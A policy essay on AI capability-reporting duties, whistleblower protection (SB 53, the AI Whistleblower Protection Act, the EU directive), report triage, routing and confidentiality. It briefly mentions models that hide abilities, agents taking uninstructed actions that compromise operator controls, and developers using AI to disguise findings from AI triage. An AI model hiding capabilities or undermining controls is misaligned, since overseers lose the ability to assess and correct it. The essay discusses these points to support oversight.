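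Banking law deals with the problem by requiring banks to look as well as report. According to GAO, most financial institutions must file reports and also have internal controls, staff training, independent audits and a designated person in charge of compliance. Requiring AI developers to run a minimum set of capability evaluations would do the same, provided they had to record every result, pass or fail. A skipped test would then leave a visible gap in the record, and submitting a result would no longer suggest that something had gone wrong.

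If the law sets a list of required tests, some developers will run only those, even though surprises are more likely to turn up outside the list. The law should therefore be more lenient about findings from voluntary tests. For example, it could waive the fine for a late report if the developer was still checking an unexpected result.

### Ways to reduce the volume

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues describe in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* how the United States and Europe moved from fixed rules to a risk-based approach so that banks would file fewer useless reports. An AI regulator could use several more specific filters.

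**Exempting what the agency already knows** is the easiest to justify. The chemical rule does this and also exempts risks that a company has already reported under certain other rules. Since AI developers can't see one another's reports, the agency could publish a list of capabilities that no longer need individual reports, with sensitive details removed. The agency should still ask how many times a developer has seen a listed capability, because independent results together provide stronger evidence.

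**Grouping minor findings** would reduce the number of documents. If developers combined the 1,992 unimportant findings in the example into groups of 20, the agency would receive about 100 summaries and could read them all. But the people writing the summaries might misjudge an important finding and list it among the minor ones. GAO found that some law enforcement agencies got nothing useful from large cash reports that combined transactions by unrelated people. AI developers should group findings by capability, not just by month, so that officials can see patterns.

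**Letting categories expire** would keep a reporting rule from becoming outdated. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Congress ordered a review of the threshold by January 2022, but the threshold was still $10,000 when GAO reported nearly three years after that deadline. A fixed capability score would become outdated much faster than a dollar threshold.

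AI reporting categories should therefore lapse automatically, perhaps after 18 months, unless the regulator renews them. The regulator will often want to renew them, since the people who use reports rarely ask for fewer. FinCEN calculated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, but law enforcement agencies told GAO they feared losing intelligence. If the regulator had to explain each renewal in public, it would at least have to check whether anyone had used the reports.

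Takáts proposes **charging banks for each report**, so that they take into account that each one makes the others harder to find. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, which would preserve the incentive without raising the industry's total costs. A fee on AI safety warnings would be a mistake, though, because it would give developers an excuse for silence. Requiring the transcript, the test settings and the number of attempts would also discourage thoughtless reports, and it would give officials useful information. Developers should be able to send these details after an urgent first notice.

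Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well. This would suit AI developers better than a general cut in fines, since careful developers would no longer need to report defensively and the rest would still face full fines.

### Ways to sort what arrives

**Ranking fields** on the form would let senders show how worried they are, contrary to the assumption that a report can't convey this. A developer could state whether the result surprised its staff, whether anyone has repeated it, and whether the company has restricted the model because of it. The last answer is the hardest to fake, because restricting a model costs money.

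Developers could still mark everything as urgent to protect themselves. The agency could limit each of ten developers to 15 top-priority reports a year, or 150 in total, and let a developer exceed the limit if it explained why. Developers might also rank an awkward finding low, so officials should not rely on the ranking alone. The form must also be short. GAO interviewed banks and other filers and found fields that were hard to complete and that law enforcement seldom used. Croxton and colleagues wanted a form that required very little information but allowed a lot.

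**Sampling the rejected reports** is unlikely to find the important ones and gives a poor estimate of how many were missed. In the example, triage rejects about 1,894 reports, including about two important ones, and leaves the agency time to study 83 more. A random sample of 83 has only about a 9% chance of including either of the two. If the agency found no important reports in the sample, it still could not be confident that it had missed fewer than about 67.

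Planting test cases would work better than random sampling. The agency could disguise 50 findings it knows are important and mix them in with the incoming reports. If triage kept 45 of them, it would be keeping about 90% of important reports, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. However, the test cases would resemble past findings and show little about how well triage recognizes something new, so random sampling is still worth some of the agency's time.

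**AI-assisted triage** could make a broad rule much more practical. A language model could quickly read all 2,011 reports, spot duplicates, and compare each report with everything the agency has received. But AI systems also make reports easier to write, so the agency may need them just to keep up. Developers would soon learn what the model ranks highly, and a developer that wanted to hide a finding could have its own AI system make the report look dull. The triage model might also come from a company whose reports it was sorting. The agency should use models from at least two developers and run them on its own secure computers because the reports are sensitive.

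The agency should use these models to set the order in which people read the reports, but not to reject any. Skimming all 2,011 at half an hour each would take about 1,000 hours, a little over half of one person's working year.

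## What protects staff who report, and can a duty work without protection?

Most legal protection for staff covers reports of lawbreaking, so it often doesn't cover a capability finding. California protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but probably not an engineer who notices one by chance. The law should protect every report it requires. Without better protection, a reporting duty might still produce some internal reports, but it would make staff take a risk that many now avoid.

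### What has changed since 2024

When researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the agreement banned even criticism based on public facts, and that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that the agreement also stopped people from revealing that they had signed it, San Francisco Public Press reports.

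OpenAI apologized after press coverage and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June.

Since then, California has passed SB 53, the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, and Congress has considered but not passed a federal law. The contract law behind the episode has changed less. SB 53 stops developers from using agreements to block the disclosures it protects, but it does not mention the threat to take back equity. In most places, a developer can still ask staff to sign a very broad nondisclosure agreement.

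### Who SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower statute already protected employees who reported a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or inside the company. SB 53 created new violations, so the statute now also protects any employee who reports that a developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk, failed to report a critical safety incident on time, or broken its own published safety framework.

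An engineer with a capability finding could sometimes use this route. If the framework promised extra safeguards for a model that can attack networks, and the company ignored a test showing that its model could, the engineer could report the broken promise. But the developer decides what to promise. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that if the law protected staff only when a company broke its own policies, companies would have a reason to adopt weaker ones. SB 53 also protects staff in other cases, but a developer can still reduce what they can report by promising less.

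If nobody has broken a law, only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", are protected when they report a danger. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

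It is hard to tell who is covered. The definition of a covered employee depends on the list of critical safety incidents, and the Labor Code's version includes a theft of model weights that damages only property. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could cover anyone who works on information security, not only the safety team. Unless a court settles this, an engineer has to guess whether they are covered before reporting.

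SB 53 may not protect even a covered employee if her finding concerns cyberattacks that a human directs, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk seems to leave them out. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can take over a company's network when told to. The developer could argue that the danger comes from the people giving the orders. The evaluator could reply that the model did everything after the first instruction by itself. Her argument seems at least as good as the developer's, but she would risk her job by relying on it.

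San Francisco Public Press describes SB 53 as protecting staff only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The covered-employee rule exists mainly to protect those predictions. The injuries and deaths in the incident list help determine who is covered, but a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Critics are right that the danger must be enormous, because it has to meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

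### Why the scope is narrow

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to "covered employees". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the amended bill, acknowledges that removing contractors left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. The governor's expert group had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Another change widened protection by lowering the number of people who must be at risk. A version that LawAI described earlier in 2025 required a risk to more than 100 people, and at some point this was reduced to 50.

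The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, explained to the newspaper that AI companies had told Wiener's team that insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi also thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet told the committee that a test based on danger gives companies no clear standard, because researchers often disagree about what is risky. They preferred the existing law, which covers illegal acts.

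The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the narrow scope but sees one advantage in it. Staff responsible for safety incidents are probably the best judges of risk, so their reports should be better informed, which matters if officials have little time to read them. But job responsibility is a crude test of who can judge risk, because it includes a security engineer who cannot interpret a virology result and excludes a contractor hired to interpret it.

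The argument about trade secrets is weaker, because SB 53 protects reports made to officials or inside the company, not to newspapers or competitors. A secure government office for receiving reports, which Bullock and Arnold recommend, would protect developers' secrets better than a rule about job titles.

Federal trade secret law also leaves a gap in protection for staff. LawAI explains that since 2016 people have had immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A dangerous capability often involves no violation, so the immunity would not clearly cover an engineer who reported one. Congress should extend the immunity to any report that an AI statute requires or protects.

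SB 53's threshold is unusually high compared with those in other laws. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects financial whistleblowers, sets no minimum amount of damage. Federal law protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith. Illinois protects any employee with a good-faith belief that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public, and New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. An AI engineer in Chicago or New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco.

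### The internal channel and the penalty for retaliation

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who reported monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that employers must post notices of these rights at work or give all employees written notice every year.

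The directors' summary is useful because a manager who ignores a finding may have to explain why to the board. The timetable is less suitable for capability findings, because if the company had to report within seven days, an evaluator could wait until three weeks after that deadline for her first update. The channel also applied to very few companies at first. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI as publicly known to meet the definition of a large frontier developer, although others probably meet it now.

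The institute also found that SB 53 requires only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but requires "reasonable cause to believe" to claim protection from retaliation. An evaluator might honestly report a result that later looks too weak to count as reasonable cause. If her manager works out who sent the report and punishes her, she may have no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel as intended.

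The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for a developer that fails to report an incident. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.002% of annual revenue. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer in some circumstances, allows courts to order a quick halt to retaliation, and lets a successful employee recover legal fees. The Institute for Law & AI expects employees to be able to win damages. Luskin complains that the act does not specify back pay or compensation and does not prevent companies from sending disputes to private arbitration.

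### The federal bills

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would cover all current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of federal violations, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

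Staff could report to regulators, the Attorney General, Congress or a supervisor. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision after 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to force the dispute into arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues consider this bill the strongest proposal so far, partly because federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe for that protection to apply. The Institute for Law & AI also views the bill favourably.

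Its main weakness is the phrase about failing to respond. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that this phrase would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a token one. They recommend deleting the phrase.

The problem is worse for capability findings than they suggest. When an evaluator first sees a dangerous result, the company has not had time to respond, so there is no failure to report yet. Read literally, the bill might not protect her when she tells her manager, even though that first message is the most important one for a reporting duty to cover.

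The table applies the two texts to four people who report a dangerous capability when nobody has broken a law.

| Who reports | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator employed by the developer | Protected if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Product engineer who notices by chance | Probably not protected | Same as the evaluator |
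| Contractor who grades answers | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee | Same as the evaluator |
| Employee of an outside evaluation organization | Not protected | Probably not protected against the developer |

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that one senator can block, and that the bill was still pending in early November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed 50 to 46 in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*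 reports that lawmakers were still aiming in November to pass a negotiated final text.

Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses in November but that their plans for AI are unclear. A bill with sponsors from both parties could well be reintroduced.

The Great American AI Act draft includes whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, omits them. That omission matters more because the FRONTIER Act would block state rules on transparency and incident reporting. If it blocked California's duties, staff could no longer report a company for breaking them. Staff in California could still report violations of the new federal duties under the state's general whistleblower statute, but staff in states with weaker statutes might have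 no protection.

### The European Union

From August 2026, the EU's general Whistleblower Directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened its reporting tool before that date, so early users could send information without that protection.

The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it is poorly suited to reports about a capability that breaks no rule. But developers that follow the EU's code of practice must describe their models' capabilities to the AI Office. An employee who knew that a description left out an important test result could probably report the omission as a breach.

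The directive goes further than SB 53 in other ways. It protects the family members of staff who report, which could matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. It also requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff might take their concerns to the EU AI Office if no American agency has the expertise to understand them. But SB 53 lists the Attorney General and federal authorities as outside recipients, and no foreign ones, so Californian staff who reported to the AI Office might lose the protection they would have had by reporting to the Attorney General.

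### When reporting is part of the job

Suppose a law requires evaluators to tell a designated official whenever a model succeeds at a dangerous task. An evaluator does so, her report delays a launch, and the company fires her two months later. She sues for retaliation, and the company argues that sending such reports was part of her job, so it doesn't count as whistleblowing.

*AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators (Ganz and Koch, 2026), explains that American states do not consistently protect "duty speech", the legal term for reports employees make as part of their job. This leaves evaluators, red-teamers and safety researchers exposed to retaliation, because raising concerns is a routine part of their work.

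A reporting duty would extend the problem to everyone it covers. A product engineer who warns the safety team about a strange transcript is now clearly doing more than her job requires. If the law required her to give that warning, her employer could use the same argument against her as against the evaluator.

A duty would also make retaliation harder to prove. If 40 evaluators filed required reports and the company dismissed one, it could cite the other 39 as evidence that it does not punish reporting. The dismissed evaluator would have to show that her report was different, perhaps because it was the only one that cost the company money.

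The strength of the company's argument would depend on the statute. It seems weak under SB 53, which reserves its broadest protection for people whose job is to deal with serious risks. Excluding the reports they make as an ordinary part of that job would leave little to protect. The federal bill covers "any lawful act" of providing the listed information, which seems to include routine reports. But it has no clause on reports made as part of someone's job, so an employer could ask a court to read in an exception for them.

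A duty to report could itself help protect staff from being fired. LawAI explains that courts in many states stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy, and a statute requiring staff to report would be good evidence of such a policy. But these rules vary by state, and even a lawyer often cannot predict whether they will apply.

Ganz and Koch recommend that statutes expressly protect disclosures made as part of a person's normal duties, without applying a stricter test to them than to other disclosures. One sentence would be enough, such as "This protection applies whether or not the person's job or any law required the report."

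Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to copy a California rule that presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would make retaliation easier to prove, but an evaluator who files a required report every week would always be within the 90 days, so her employer would have to justify any dismissal or demotion, even one unrelated to her reports. A legislature could limit the presumption to reports that led the company to delay or restrict a model, or that the employee escalated above the usual recipient.

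### Retaliation so far

The public record of retaliation at AI developers is short and hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Her case was not mainly about a capability finding, but coworkers who have one may still take it as a warning.

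Kokotajlo's case ended better, but OpenAI backed down because of press coverage rather than a court ruling. Staff cannot count on such coverage, especially if the finding is too dangerous to describe in public. Better evidence on SB 53 may come soon, since the Attorney General must publish an anonymized summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 2027.

A narrow definition of who is covered can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened in finance. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the act to employees of subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. AI developer staff who may not count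 as covered employees could face a similar wait for the law to become clear.

Nondisclosure agreements deter people from reporting partly because employees often do not know which ones are unenforceable, according to a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report that Sayidali and colleagues cite. The SEC deals with this by penalizing companies for agreements that impede reports to it, whether or not they have silenced anyone. It brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one penalty was $18 million. An AI agency could do the same with far less effort, because it would have to read only a few developers' contracts.

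Developers' own policies can go further than the law. Anthropic's, for example, encourages staff to talk to METR's embedded team. But SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient for reports, so an engineer who shows the team a transcript seems to rely on Anthropic's goodwill for protection. A written policy would reduce that risk. Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies. Publishing the policies would let staff compare developers' promises before they have anything to report.

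### Can a duty work without protection?

There is little direct evidence on whether a duty to report can work without protection. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This shows that insiders are valuable, but not how many would have stayed silent without legal protection. The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues suggests that protection encourages both truthful and fraudulent reports.

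A duty alone would probably be weak, because staff could expect to lose more by reporting than by staying silent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer thinks reporting an awkward result carries a 5% chance of losing her job and $1 million in pay and equity. Reporting then has an expected cost of $50,000. If the government would discover her silence one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500,000 to make reporting the cheaper choice, and few legislators would want to fine an engineer that much for failing to report. Protection that cut the chance of losing her job to 1% would lower the required fine to $100,000.

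The sum of $1 million is plausible. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Equity vests over several years, and staff can often sell it only when the company allows. The federal bill's double back pay might not cover unvested equity, because courts have disagreed about how to treat it. Gitau and colleagues would list equity explicitly among the bill's remedies.

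Many engineers at AI developers hold visas that depend on their employer, so an engineer fired for reporting could have to leave the country before a court hears the case. Gitau and colleagues propose giving people whose employers retaliate in this way up to two years of work authorization and protection from removal, renewable while their complaint is pending.

Protection also has to be at least as broad as the duty, or staff could lose their jobs for making reports the law requires. A law that only added a duty to SB 53 would leave this gap. It might require a contractor to report a model that took over a computer, but SB 53 does not protect contractors. It might also require an evaluator to report a single unrepeated success, which SB 53 might not protect because one success might not give her reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger.

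A legislature can avoid this by defining the duty and the protection together. The law would protect anyone with a duty to report for any report they honestly believed the duty required, even one that turned out to be wrong. The protection would cover every step, from the first message to the designated official through a later report to the government if the official did nothing. It would exclude reports the sender knew to be false.

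Outside evaluators need protection on different terms because the developer does not employ them. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and letting them sue the developer directly. If legislators will not protect outside evaluators or contractors, the law should not penalize those people for failing to report.

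## Where should reports go, how fast, and who may use them?

A capability report should go to one federal office with technical staff, which would pass it to whoever can prepare for the capability. Serious findings need a brief notice within days, while lesser ones can wait for a quarterly summary. The United States has parts of such a system, but they are voluntary and mostly concern incidents. Congress could encourage candid reports by limiting how the government uses them, though the limits in the AI Incident Reporting Act need revision.

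### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The 2024 proposal from IAPS is probably the most detailed. Joe O'Brien and five colleagues interviewed 66 experts for it. They took the basic idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Under the proposal, people who discover an AI capability of concern would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass important reports to defenders such as government agencies, AI companies and DNA synthesis firms.

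Defenders have a head start only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Under the proposal, the coordinator therefore alerts defenders before the public is told.

In the earlier example, a contractor was grading an unreleased model's answers when the model wrote working attack code. The designated official reports this to the coordinator, who sends the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the result and warns the maker of the vulnerable software, while the developer tightens security around the model. CISA and the developer can then use the model to find similar flaws in power or water systems and get them fixed. In IAPS's own fictional example, a hostile state builds an equally capable model a year later and achieves very little with it. That ending is optimistic, but it shows how defenders could use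 the extra time to fix flaws before an attacker can exploit them.

Capability findings are only partly comparable to software flaws. A software flaw can usually be fixed, and publishing it after that does little harm. Nobody can patch the general ability to find flaws or to give good advice on growing a virus. A developer can restrict its own model, but other developers will probably train similar ones. The coordinator would therefore have no patch to wait for and would have to judge when defenders are ready enough for publication.

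Some capabilities also lack an obvious defender. The Department of Energy could lead on nuclear weapons, but no agency clearly deals with models that deceive people or act autonomously. IAPS would have the coordinator handle those reports until it found someone better placed to take them.

### What exists now

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. IAPS had suggested the bureau as a possible coordinator, along with CISA, an office in the Department of Energy, and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests models. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation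 and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because a recent order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

CAISSI mostly acts as a finder. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new test of 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI. Scale AI has used the test on about 30 frontier models.

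CAISSI has also begun to invite reports. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices for developers with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). They include sharing information about "control incidents" and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Most capability findings would not qualify as control incidents or near misses. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an event is a control incident only if an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that came close to being a control incident. Claude Mythos Preview was following instructions when it completed The Last Ones, so that result was neither. The reporting process that the White House has asked Emil Michael to design is also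 for incidents.

A separate White House framework does concern capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing how well advanced American models can hack. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures or the start date. The framework was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell who receives the results or how recipients may use them.

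CAISSI may be too weak to coordinate anything at present. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments and has no permanent director. Its staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office. The article is an aggregator's summary, so it deserves some caution. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, and IAPS estimated that a coordinator alone would need $8 million and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year.

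The UK's AI Security Institute also mainly looks for capabilities itself, and it relies on developers' cooperation to do so. In 2023 several companies promised to let it test models before release. The following year the British and American institutes agreed to develop evaluations together, but IAPS noted that it was unclear what information they could legally share.

### Notice, summary or publication

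An immediate notice followed by a fuller report suits findings that are serious but uncertain. The notice lets officials start preparing while the developer repeats the test. Wei and Heim recommend this format for severe AI incidents, and the EU's AI Act allows an incomplete first report. Some notices will be false alarms, so the developer should also be required to send a correction if repeat tests don't confirm the result.

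Periodic summaries reduce the pressure on the people who assess a model. If a report is due before release, assessors who want another two weeks must delay a launch that may be worth millions, so they have a reason to rush. Arnold and Llerena cite METR for the argument that periodic reports avoid this incentive and save time. Summaries also show gradual gains in capability, which several experts told IAPS can accumulate into a crisis if the government reacts only to sudden jumps.

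Periodic reports are too slow for urgent findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival models will have the same capability in six months and defenders need four months to prepare. If the developer reports the finding within a week, defenders have more than seven weeks to spare. If the finding waits three months for the next summary, they finish preparing a month after rival models have the capability. A developer could also release a much stronger model the day after filing a summary, and officials might not see an assessment for almost a quarter. Such a release should require a brief notice, even if the full assessment comes later.

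Public disclosure lets people outside government examine the findings. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, policy specialists and staff at rival developers studied the published facts and asked many of the most useful questions, according to Arnold and Llerena. But attackers can also learn from publication what is possible. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the result without the method. For example, it could report that a model completed three attacks in ten attempts, from which the public would learn a good deal about the model without learning how to carry out an attack.

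No law sets the timetable below. Its seven-day limit comes from the AI Incident Reporting Act, and the other deadlines are suggestions.

| Finding | First report | Fuller report | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can exploit an unpatched flaw in real software | Within 24 hours, with details for the software's maker | Within seven days | After the maker releases a fix |
| First success at a listed dangerous task, or evidence that a model hid an ability | Within seven days | Within 30 days, after repeat tests | The result without the method, once defenders have had time to prepare |
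| Weak or partial results and gradual gains | In a quarterly summary | If officials ask | Combined figures once a year |
| A capability the agency already knows about | A count in the quarterly summary | None | None |

A finding can move up the table, for example when two weak results together suggest a complete attack. The 24-hour limit is reasonable because the notice can be a single paragraph and every day of delay leaves people running vulnerable software.

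### Keeping reports secret

A capability report may contain a working exploit, the prompts that got a model to give useful advice about a pathogen, or a training method that competitors would like to copy. IAPS would keep model architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques out of reports, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. Defenders can usually prepare without these details. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving details of dangerous capabilities to only some of the participating agencies.

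Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The coordinator could therefore ask for reports in two parts. Many defenders could read a short notice describing the capability and the strength of the evidence. The prompts, transcripts and exploit code would go in an annex that only the coordinator and the defenders who need it could open.

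Some findings put the finder at legal risk. IAPS warns that if a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it could face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling secrets, although the use of AI raises new legal questions. An evaluator who fears prosecution might delete the transcript and tell nobody. The law should protect people who send such material straight to a secure government channel.

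### The limits in the AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up procedures for protecting sensitive reports. It would also restrict what others can do with them:

- Nobody could obtain a report through a freedom-of-information request or under state and local disclosure laws.
- Filing a report would not waive trade secret protection or the confidentiality of legal advice.
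- Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, or demand it during the case. The same would apply to material created solely to prepare the report.
- No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

The bill makes three exceptions to the limits on evidence and regulation. Federal agencies could use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty itself. And a developer would remain liable for whatever the report describes if someone could prove the case with independently obtained information.

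The safety exception is broad, because a cyber or weapons capability is reportable only if it could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Suppose an official reads that an unreleased model can help a novice make a pathogen, and wants to delay the model's release. An order to delay would regulate the developer, but it would also prevent a risk, so the exception should allow the official to rely on the report. The official would still need authority from another law to issue the order, since this bill grants none.

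It is less clear whether the ban would also block general rules. If ten reports showed that developers were testing dangerous models on badly secured computers, the government might want to set a security standard for all developers. Any developer that had reported could object that its own information was being used to regulate it. The government would probably answer that the standard prevents a risk, and might win, but the dispute could take years. Informing regulators was one of the three goals that Kolt and colleagues set for reporting, so a ban that makes officials hesitate to write rules partly defeats the purpose of reporting. Congress should limit the ban to penalties for past conduct that a report reveals.

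### Does immunity buy candour?

Immunity probably does less to encourage candid reports about capabilities than about incidents. A developer that reports a break-in may fear a lawsuit from the victim. Test results have usually hurt nobody, so a developer reporting them is more worried about a delayed release, which the bill's safety exception would still allow.

Immunity matters more if somebody later uses the model to cause harm. The victims would want to prove that the developer knew what the model could do. They could not use its report, but they could still ask for the original test logs, because the developer did not create those solely for the report. To shield the results of follow-up tests, a cautious developer might have its lawyers order them and claim that they were run only to prepare a report. The statute should specify that test results never qualify for this protection.

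The evidence on immunity is mixed. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. That measures what physicians expected to do, and a company's lawyers may reason differently. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari, who found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Attorneys general enforce the law, so reporting can help even when the recipient can punish the company.

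The bill's immunity has two gaps that affect staff. It protects the developer that files a report, but not the engineer whose unauthorized test the report describes. The immunity could also hurt an evaluator who loses her job over a finding. If she sued for retaliation, she could not use the company's report to show what she had found, because her case would be a civil action against the developer. The developer might argue that even her message to the designated official was material created solely to prepare the report. Congress should add an exception for retaliation cases.

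### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation separates the people who collect confidential reports from those who punish mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them, but NASA runs the system and removes their names from the reports. A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and has no regulatory authority.

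The FAA can't use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain other conditions. This protection is stronger than the AI bill's, which a developer would lose once someone had independent evidence. A pilot who reports can avoid a fine even if the FAA learns of the mistake from somebody else.

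The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some contained safety information not available elsewhere. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to confidentiality and the limits on enforcement, and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early. The number of reports shows that people trust the system, but not how many accidents the reports prevented.

NASA also runs a railway version of the system, but it did much worse, so a trusted, neutral recipient was evidently not enough. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

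Aviation's voluntary reporting model would be harder to apply to AI developers. There are so few frontier developers that removing a name from a report may not hide who sent it, especially if the report describes a distinctive test. Developers also compete on the capabilities they would be reporting. And aviation does not rely on voluntary reports for its most serious events, because airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA.

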